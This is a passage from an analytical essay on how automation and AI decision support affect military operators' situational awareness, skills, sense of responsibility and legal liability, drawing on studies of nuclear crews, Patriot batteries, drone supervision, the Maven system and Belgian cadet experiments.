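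The figure of −0.90 is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch had worked on both. The idea is plausible, and it fits the separate finding that people follow a wrong recommendation more readily than wrong information. But two experiments from one group of researchers are not enough to justify a rule for weapon design.

### What happened with nuclear crews

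Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, by hand and with three levels of help from software that guided them through the procedure. During the test, a valve that should have closed stayed open.

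The crews' situational awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, in which awareness falls as automation increases. When the software did more, their workload did not fall, and they did not handle the stuck valve significantly worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most serious objection was to how the study measured awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked operators afterwards how important various plant readings were, and compared their answers with those of experts. An operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed, which is what the operator needs to know in an emergency. The reported gain in awareness may therefore have been a gain in general understanding of the plant.

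They also objected that the failure was in the valve, not the guidance software. This objection is only half convincing. The stuck valve kept the software from going on to its next step, so the crews had to work out what was wrong and deal with it, and operators of real systems will often face this kind of problem. But the software never gave the crews bad advice or failed to warn them when it should have, so the study can't show how they would have coped with either.

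Wickens and colleagues also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. They added that Jamieson and Skraaning had largely discounted the crews' own reports of feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their scepticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They answered the complaint about numbers by adding data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no significant effect on response times or task performance. That makes a large undetected effect less likely in this kind of work. Their point about the crews' own impressions is fair, since people may dislike unfamiliar software without performing any worse.

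In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple experiments cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems. If that is right, it limits their own study too. A nuclear crew following a written procedure works in very different conditions from an air-defence crew with a missile approaching, so a result from the control room may not hold in the operations room.

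Wickens and colleagues accept that the lumberjack effect remains unproven in realistic work. They note that aviation accident reports often point to lost awareness, but those reports leave out the flights on which a crew lost awareness without consequence or took over from a failed autopilot without trouble. The laboratory evidence is enough to expect some loss of awareness in a military crew that mostly watches the automation, but not to estimate confidently how much.

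Artificial intelligence has made this question more pressing, but research on AI has so far provided little evidence to answer it. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) states that AI improves situational awareness, but the article is an analysis of strengths and weaknesses and doesn't test that claim by experiment. The published results of the US Air Force's DASH experiments cover how fast people and software made plans and how many of the plans were workable. These results don't show how well staff understood the situation, since an officer could have approved an excellent plan without knowing which airfields were closed. Organisers of such an exercise could measure this with little effort by pausing it occasionally and asking participants what they know about the situation.

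### Taking over in under a minute

A loss of awareness matters more when operators have less time to recover it. Suppose a warship's automatic defences detect an anti-ship missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and wrongly label it a friendly aircraft. The crew must destroy it at least 3 kilometres from the ship, a distance it reaches after about 57 seconds. The ship's interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so the crew have about 52 seconds from detection to notice the error and launch.

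In that time somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to override the label, and act. These are invented timings for two crews with the same equipment:

| Step | Crew that has been classifying contacts by hand | Crew that has been watching the software do it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Understanding | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Deciding | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
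| Acting | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 25 seconds | 60 seconds |

The crew that has been working by hand launches with 27 seconds to spare, while the crew that has been watching launches 8 seconds too late. The watching crew decides and acts just as quickly, so all its delay comes from catching up with the situation. Taking twenty seconds to notice seems plausible, since many people in Parasuraman's experiment failed to spot an abnormal gauge within the ten seconds they had.

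If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, a crew has only about 14 seconds to launch. Both crews fail at that speed, and no practicable amount of awareness would save the ship after the software's mistake. A commander facing such missiles therefore gains little from keeping a person ready to take over after an error, and has to rely on the software to get the label right.

Some faults are present long before a missile appears. If the software is mislabelling contacts because somebody left it in training mode an hour earlier, an alert crew may notice while there is no time pressure. They can then correct the mode before a missile's speed limits how long they have to find the fault. Awareness of the machine's state is most valuable during this quiet period, when the crew has the least reason to check it.

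## How does the operator's job change?

As automation takes over a task, the person who used to do it becomes the machine's supervisor, who sets its goals, monitors it, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the idea to Thomas Sheridan's work on spaceflight. Radio commands can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so Sheridan proposed giving some of the control to an onboard computer.

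Sheridan listed five things that supervisors still do. In the radar post, the crew *plan* what to defend and *teach* the software by entering settings, such as the routes that airliners use. They then *monitor* the software, *intervene* if it goes wrong, and *learn* from the results.

Automation shifts human error from judging individual aircraft to supervising the software that judges them. An operator who misreads an aircraft's height misjudges that one aircraft, but a supervisor who enters an air route wrongly can make the software misjudge every airliner on it. Hawley and colleagues warn that such higher-level errors can do more damage than the errors automation removes.

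### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about how automation changes the operator's job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge describes designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. The designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

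Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. After years of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but operators who take over in an emergency have no time to do this (the out-of-the-loop problem). Something has usually gone wrong by then, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

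Monitoring is also hard, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only ask whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

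In many military tasks, an operator can sometimes correct the software because he or she may have information the software lacks. For example, an officer who has just heard by telephone that a friendly jet is returning with a broken transponder can correct the software without being better at reading radar.

Bainbridge also recognised that some failures do not require a skilled operator to step in. If stopping is safe and causes little disruption, the machine can shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and engineers who cannot make that response reliable should not build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. A drone that loses its target can often abort the attack. An air-defence crew has no similarly safe option, because it cannot choose whether the enemy attacks, and holding fire may let a threat through.

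### The argument applied to a Patriot crew

In the Patriot air-defence system, one officer identifies contacts and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The system needs the crew's permission to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it.

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who criticised Patriot's early control panel, worked with the system for more than 35 years. His account in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) closely fits Bainbridge's argument. The computer took over the fast calculations needed to hit a ballistic missile, while the crew had to sort out the ambiguous contacts that its rules handled badly. In automatic mode, the crew had few chances to influence the computer's decisions. After Patriots shot down two allied jets in 2003, a general asked Hawley's laboratory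 how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Bainbridge's argument implied that the crews needed more training, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut their training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Its own inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley thought this left the crews, like the software, unable to cope with unexpected situations.

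In 2017 he reported that crews were learning to question the system's classifications, but training was still too short and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The old mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

This evidence does not show how much skill the crews lost because of automation. An inexperienced crew with a manual system would have made mistakes too, and Hawley, who had warned of these problems in 1992, was partly judging his own prediction. But automation and inexperience are hard to separate as causes, because the Army's trust in the automatic mode probably made it seem safe to cut training. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew have the authority to stop it.

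### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre distinguishes three roles that people play in an attack. An *essential operator* does work the weapon needs to hit its target. A *moral agent* judges whether the attack is worth the harm it may cause. A *fail-safe* stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

A US F-15E crew played all three roles over Serbia on 17 April 1999. They launched a missile at the reported position of a radar, and the weapons officer steered it using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a church and nothing that the crew could identify as a radar.

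Automating the essential operator's work can make a weapon more accurate. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, and Scharre notes that its crew could still be moral agents and fail-safes if they had a live picture and a way to abort. But the officer in the F-15E was watching the picture because the missile needed steering. If the weapon guides itself, the crew lose that reason to watch, so they may perform the other two roles less well.

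Without a moral agent during the attack, people can judge only beforehand whether it is worthwhile. That judgement may be enough for a warship on the open sea. In Serbia, the planners had presumably judged that a radar was worth attacking, but that judgement did not cover a church.

Without a fail-safe, a mistaken attack goes ahead, and the same fault may cause more. Scharre's preferred arrangement resembles C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells fired at bases. It tracks and aims by itself and automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft. An operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise firing. Scharre says this works only if training and unit culture keep the operator actively involved.

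Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* questions whether human override is reliable at all. It asks why a tired operator under stress would do better in a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive combat data. But the operator may not need to handle the situation. The F-15E crew only had to see that the target was not the one they expected, and they had somewhere safe to send the missile. The objection is stronger in air defence, where stopping can be as dangerous as firing.

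Scharre calls teams that combine human and machine judgement "centaurs", a term from chess. He acknowledges that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds to move, the human adds nothing to the computer's play and may introduce mistakes. Sparrow and Henschke, in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, argue that future teams are more likely to have machines directing people.

### Drone crews

A drone crew's workload can quickly go from too light to too heavy. The crew may watch a quiet house for hours while the autopilot holds the aircraft's course. If troops nearby then come under fire, the crew may have to reposition the drone, follow several people on camera, answer radio calls and look for civilians, all at once.

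Better vigilance would help with only some of the resulting errors. In the 2010 Uruzgan attack, image analysts noticed children and told the drone crew, but the attack went ahead.

Investigators often divide drone accidents into equipment failures and human factors, which include crew mistakes and poor training. Like the fratricide share in Iraq, the share due to human factors is a poor guide to how often people make mistakes. If better engines cut a fleet's accidents from equipment failures from 70 a year to 10, its 30 accidents from crew errors would rise from 30% of all accidents to 75%.

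It is also unclear how to classify the 2023 case in which a Reaper's lost-link software set the engine to full power on the runway, since people wrote that software. Accident rates per landing or per flight hour, sorted by cause, would be more informative.

### One person and many drones

The US Defense Department has long planned for operators to become supervisors of autonomous systems. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*, expected this change to require new kinds of decision support. If one person supervises several drones, some of them will have to wait for attention. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, warned that growing volumes of information and a faster pace of operations could limit what such supervisors achieve.

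Suppose a drone works alone for ten minutes on average and then needs two minutes of attention. If the drones took turns perfectly, one person could serve six without any delay, but in practice they will sometimes need help at the same time. The table shows how the waits grow, using a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around these invented averages.

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention |
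|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 45 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| 10 | 98% | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

How many drones one person can manage depends on how long each drone can safely wait for help. A supervisor may be able to manage ten drones that are mapping a coastline, since they can circle until the supervisor is free, but not three that might each find a target that will disappear within 30 seconds. A force could shorten the waits by using drones that need less help, but the supervisor would then know less about each one when it did need help.

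How much computer assistance helps depends on the workload. In experiments that Bainbridge reviewed, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. In another experiment, the computer took over decisions once a queue of tasks had formed. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the machine does more or less depending on the situation, and it could shorten the waits in the table. But the supervisor has to know which tasks the computer has taken, or each may leave the same drone to the other.

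Supervisors may also step in at the wrong times. In a 1972 study that Bainbridge cited, people let a computer assign most of the work when they were not busy, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. A swarm supervisor who did the same would take on extra decisions when they had the least time to make them well.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003.

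The comparison is better evidence of efficiency than of accuracy. The corps developed Maven through exercises, and its commander judged progress by efficiency in handling targets. Some of the saving probably came from changes that do not require AI, such as direct access to satellite data and digital forms for sending requests between offices.

Probasco writes that without Maven, staff gather and process data, match weapons to targets and seek permission by hand, with many chances for error. Software that passes coordinates directly from one step to the next prevents copying mistakes. But a clerk copying coordinates onto a map might also notice that they fall on a hospital. Such a check may not be in anyone's job description, so a designer could remove it without knowing it existed.

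Many weak checks can add up to a useful one. If ten people handle each target and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team shrinks to two people, that chance falls to about 10%. To bring it back to 40%, each of the two would need about a 23% chance of noticing the mistake. Real colleagues' checks are not independent, so the loss would be smaller, but the remaining analysts would still have to check more carefully than their predecessors did.

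Operators may have little time for each decision. Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If a cell of 20 people made them all, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. If a second person checked every decision, each of the two would have an average of 36 seconds.

Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Using one system saves people from re-entering data, but it can leave them without a second system whose different answer might have revealed a mistake.

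### Lost skills and new work

The analysts who first used Maven could compare its output with years of their own work. Bainbridge worried that early supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her point that supervisors without them would not know what to look for. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) likewise concluded that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

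Armed forces are more likely than most employers to need the skills that software has replaced, because an enemy has good reason to jam or sabotage the software that people depend on most. To maintain such skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A targeting cell could have analysts identify some targets before they see the software's answer. Bainbridge recognised that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

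Automation also creates new work. Maven's developers and soldiers built, tested and revised its software in 90-day cycles. The people who retrain and configure such software can affect more targets than any single analyst. In one case, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with developers to improve it. The soldiers could start the repair only because they recognised poor results, which takes some of the skill that automation may erode.

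### Who is deciding?

When the work is divided this way, it can be hard to say who chose a target. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the capacity to decide and act now arises from the interaction between people and machines rather than from either alone. She calls this distributed agency. The room it leaves for human choice varies by degree from one arrangement to another. A headquarters may combine many such arrangements, with one program's output becoming another's input. Bode warns that a person who only approves the result may have only the appearance of control.

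A named commander still approves the strike and can refuse it. But in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgement. Describing agency as shared between people and machines could make that easier. Deveraux (2026) wants US policy to define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, which could give commanders at each level clearer guidance on when to use autonomous weapons.

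Both sides can be right, because a commander's authority to decide is different from their influence on the result. Suppose software reduces 3,000 contacts to a list of 40, and a commander approves ten strikes from it. The commander chose those ten, but had no chance to consider any real threat among the 2,960 the software left out.

An exercise could measure how much influence the commander has. Organisers could give several commanders the same list and compare the strikes they approve, then change the software's settings and see how much the approvals change. If the settings matter much more than the choice of commander, better training for commanders will prevent few errors, and the force should pay more attention to the people who choose the settings.

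## Do people give up responsibility along with the task?

A commander who picks ten strikes from a software-generated list may also feel less responsible for the result, and other people may assign more or less blame than the commander feels. Four things can change independently when a machine takes over part of a task.

*Control* is how much a person's choices affect what happens. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having caused an outcome. *Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame for the outcome, and *legal liability* means that a court can punish the person or order them to pay compensation.

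Suppose the radar operator approves a recommendation to fire and the contact turns out to be an airliner. If the screen showed only the word "hostile" and the operator had five seconds to object, the operator had little control. The operator might still feel responsible for killing the passengers, or might feel that the computer killed them. The operator deserves blame only to the extent that anyone could have found out more in five seconds, and a court's ability to convict depends on what the law required the operator to know or intend. People can also accept more responsibility than their control suggests. Ramos did so after his platoon fired on other Rangers, although every report he had supported the same conclusion.

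### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from the harm they do. She thought this happened partly because of physical and emotional distance, and partly because people come to treat the computer as an authority.

She cited the military psychologist Dave Grossman on distance. He found that many soldiers refused to kill hand to hand but almost none refused to fire from far away. She also cited Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person and only 35% when they could not.

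Milgram's participants obeyed a man in the room, so the experiment shows the effect of distance but not of computers. A screen can also reduce distance. The F-15E crew over Serbia diverted their missile because its camera showed them a church, which an artillery crew firing at the same coordinates would not have seen.

Cummings's example of a computer as an authority is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but she feared that a long record of accurate predictions would turn its advice into the default. A doctor could then think the computer had decided to switch off life support. She also criticised a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because she thought it made planning an attack feel like a game. She had no data on whether the dog changed anybody's decisions.

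Experiments with money offer some support for the idea that people give up responsibility when they delegate a task. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, who behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give somebody else gave significantly less. Those who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Generous people used it more often than selfish ones, so the smaller gifts probably weren't just a result of selfish people choosing to use it. But these participants were keeping money for themselves, while a military operator usually gains nothing personally from a wrong strike.

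### What Belgian cadets felt

Psychologists can measure the sense of agency by asking people how responsible they feel, though some will give whatever answer sounds best. A less direct method uses *intentional binding*, which means that when people deliberately cause something, the delay between their action and its effect seems shorter than when they are passive. A participant might press a key, hear a tone half a second later, and estimate the delay. A lower estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

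Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, used both measures with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators looking at a grid that showed groups of ten allies and sometimes an enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies, while an attack would destroy it but might kill allies nearby. In the hard cases, 10, 20 or 30 allies were at risk, each with a 10% to 50% chance of dying. For example, an attack that put 30 allies at 20% risk would kill six on average, so holding fire would lead to fewer deaths. An attack that put ten allies at 40% risk would kill four on average, fewer than the enemy would kill if left alone.

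Each cadet worked with three kinds of help from the software. One highlighted the area around the enemy, another added a scale showing the risk to allies, and the third replaced the scale with a recommendation on whether to attack. The cadets rated their responsibility from −100 (none) to 100 (full).

| Help from the software | Average felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
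|---|---|---|
| Highlighted area only | 84 | 94% |
| Highlighted area and risk scale | 72 | 93% |
| Highlighted area and recommendation | 59 | 96% |

Cadets felt significantly less responsible when shown either the scale or the recommendation than when shown only the highlighted area. They felt less responsible with the recommendation than with the scale, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. The scale had an effect even though it only displayed a risk and left the whole choice to the cadet. People may therefore feel less responsible even when they use software that armed forces regard as merely providing information.

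But the cadets did not make noticeably worse choices when they felt less responsible. Intentional binding did not change with the kind of help either, although it had weakened as automation increased in an earlier flight simulation that Salatino and colleagues describe. They suggest that the time estimates and the ratings reflect different mental processes. Binding may also have stayed the same because the Belgian software only advised, so the cadets always pressed the key themselves. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

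Binding was weaker in the hard cases than in the easy ones, regardless of what the software did. The researchers had expected the opposite. A difficult choice may weaken people's sense that they caused the outcome, even when no machine is involved.

The same team added time pressure in a later experiment, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-six cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with civilians and infrastructure also at risk. In some blocks, an AI gave a recommendation before they decided. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated their responsibility for it on the same scale.

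The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. These differences were statistically significant but small. The six-point drop with AI is 3% of the 200-point scale, and participants still felt mostly responsible for what they did.

The researchers predicted that time pressure would make participants rely more on the AI. They interpret the lower ratings as support for this, but the ratings for time pressure combine decisions made with and without AI, so they can't show greater reliance on it. Only the type of scenario had a reported effect on how often participants attacked.

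Together, the two experiments give fair evidence that military trainees feel somewhat less responsible when software helps them, but no evidence that they take less care as a result. The experiments also can't show what would happen after a thousand real approvals. The sense of responsibility might fade much further, or a single death might bring it back.

Military life may affect the sense of agency too. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared officer cadets with civilians and found that cadets had a lower sense of agency when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying helped somebody. The orders did not come from a machine, but if a headquarters treats software recommendations almost as orders, refusing one could feel similarly unnatural.

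### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the system that failed.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

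Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

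Elish argues that the public heard far more about these operators' mistakes than about those of designers, managers and regulators. The official inquiries in both cases did discuss design, so the distortion was mostly in the news coverage. Elish does not claim that the operators did everything right. The Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover, and a better-trained crew might have done so.

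Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had no way of seeing it. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, when people want an explanation and the operator's actions are the easiest part to understand. This is plausible, but a few well-known accidents can't show how often it happens.

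The aftermath of the *John S. McCain* collision partly fits her account, since the US Navy at first blamed the crew and only later changed the controls. But the crew had also made serious mistakes.

### Shedding blame and absorbing it

The moral buffer makes operators feel less responsible for a decision, while the moral crumple zone leads others to hold them responsible for it. Both can affect the same person. An operator who approves 300 recommendations a week may come to feel that the software is deciding, and so may not check a recommendation that is wrong. If a wrong strike follows, the operator may still be blamed, because their name is beside the approval in the log.

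People further from the weapon may escape blame more easily. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This is compatible with Elish's account, because her operators had delegated nothing themselves and were supervising machines that somebody else had chosen. A commander who brings in a system could therefore escape blame because of it, while the operator who supervises it is blamed instead.

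Telling people in advance that they will be held accountable can reduce errors, if the accountability covers the right task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with another flight simulation, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong prompts. Making participants accountable only for steering did not help. A force that wants operators to question targets should therefore not judge them mainly on how many targets they process.

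Fear of blame can also make people defer more to software. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software predicted reoffending very reliably but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. An operator might reason the same way, because after a mistake it is easier to point to the software's recommendation than to explain why they overrode it.

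Cummings suggested involving as few people as possible in a decision, since people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share. But each extra person also has some chance of noticing a mistake. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the extra people check the decision or assume that somebody else has. A force could keep several people but give each a separate question to answer, such as whether the location is current or whether civilians are nearby.

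### Is it wrong to defer to a machine?

Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft, think strong automation bias (following a machine despite knowing of evidence against its advice) is a moral problem even apart from the errors it causes. They argue that it undermines the operator's agency.

Jovchevski and colleagues' first argument is about consistency. A radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked for years, and judges that it is probably not benign. The software labels it benign, and the radiologist sends the patient home. They argue that the radiologist has acted against his or her own belief and so has not acted autonomously.

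They concede that this applies only if the radiologist is confident. An unsure radiologist may trust the software more than their own reading, in which case following it is consistent with their beliefs. They add that one mistake by the software need not change anyone's overall opinion of it, but an operator who keeps deferring as mistakes accumulate no longer seems to be weighing evidence.

The organisation may also bear much of the fault. If operators have to write a justification each time they disagree with the software, and get little practice in judging for themselves, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

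Ordinary reliance on instruments is a good test of these arguments. A pilot in cloud may feel certain that the aircraft is level while the instruments show it turning. Instructors teach pilots to trust the instruments, and nobody thinks that a pilot who does so has given up any agency, because the pilot knows which evidence is more reliable in cloud and acts on it. Much the same is true of patients who follow a surgeon's advice against their own hunch. So it can't be wrong in itself to defer to a tool or another person over one's first impression, even when that impression feels certain.

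Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check. They object to deference when the person has a specific reason to doubt the system's output. In their example, a loan officer accepts a credit-scoring program's rejection of an applicant with an irregular income, despite knowing that the program has data on too few such applicants. The military equivalent would be an analyst who accepts recognition software's label for a vehicle in snow, despite knowing that the software was trained in the desert.

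That seems right, but then the fault is ignoring a relevant reason, not deferring. It would be just as wrong to accept the word of a human expert who had only worked in the desert.

Jovchevski and colleagues' argument about duty is harder to answer. Armed forces keep a person in the loop so that somebody will treat each recommendation as open to question. An operator who can say only that the system is usually right has not given a reason for killing these particular people. Jovchevski and colleagues find a wrong strike caused by such deference more troubling than the same strike by a weapon openly authorized to decide.

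An altimeter reading is a matter of fact, but a recommendation to strike also depends on how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Software's good record at recognising vehicles is not evidence that it judges acceptable risk well. An operator could therefore reasonably defer to software about whether a vehicle is a tank, but would still have to judge whether to destroy it beside a clinic. If the operator has no time to make that judgement, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call an approval automation bias. They consider the approvals reportedly given after a few seconds in Gaza a misuse of the system instead.

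### When is an unquestioned mistake a crime?

Criminal responsibility is narrower than moral responsibility because it usually requires a particular state of mind. Bo (2025) writes in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. An operator who kills civilians, honestly believing they are soldiers, generally lacks that intent.

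Suppose software labels a bus full of civilians as a troop carrier. An operator who notices the mistake and lets the attack go ahead kills intentionally, and Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, sees little difficulty in holding that operator responsible for a war crime. But Coco warns that if the operator never doubts the label, automation bias may remove the mental element the crime requires. An operator who trusts the machine completely would then be safer from prosecution than one who has doubts.

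The hardest case is an operator who approves an attack without looking, despite knowing that the software often mislabels buses. The operator does not want to kill civilians but has knowingly taken a serious risk of doing so. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people for what they knew and for the risks they took. A court would then ask whether the operator could foresee and understand the danger of using the system.

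She also expects more cases about omissions, because people who supervise machines mostly go wrong by failing to step in. In general, criminal law punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. An operator with five seconds to veto an attack may have had a duty to act but no real ability to do so.

These are predictions, since Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system when she wrote. The change she expects would close part of the gap in accountability, but it could also make operators a legal crumple zone. Bo warns that courts may place too much responsibility on them, as people have done with pilots even though automation took over more of the flying.

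Military law can already punish some carelessness that is not a war crime. The captain of the *John S. McCain* pleaded guilty to negligence after his ship collided with a tanker, although nobody suggested that he intended the collision.

### Machine error against human error

Bo was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who doubts that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. Soldiers already make honest mistakes that are not crimes, such as attacking a vehicle they take for an enemy tank. Heller argues that machines would matter only if they widened this gap in accountability, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

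Bo's main objection is that one can't cleanly separate the two kinds of error. For example, software might recommend a strike on a delivery van after the people who labelled its training images confused vans with military vehicles and an officer set a low threshold for alerts. The operator might then approve the strike in thirty seconds because forty more recommendations were waiting. A clerk could record this as one machine error, one operator error or several human errors. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a real mistake by a person that earlier parts of the system made inevitable.

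She adds that nobody has good figures on human targeting mistakes to compare with a machine's accuracy. Obeying the law of war also requires judgements about context, not just accurate recognition of objects.

These are good reasons to distrust any statistic that divides wrong strikes into the machine's and the operator's, but weaker reasons to give up comparison altogether. One can still compare a targeting team that has the software with one that doesn't, counting how many civilians each would have attacked and how many real threats each would have missed. This doesn't require deciding whether the machine or the operator caused each error. If the team with the software did much better, Heller would have a strong argument for using it, even if the team's remaining mistakes were harder to attribute.

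Fewer mistakes would not settle who is accountable, though. Bo does not accept that the existing accountability gap is inevitable. She quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in ordinary air strikes: the planner blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe themselves innocent while civilians die. When software is involved, each of them can blame that too.

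### Can the commander answer for it?

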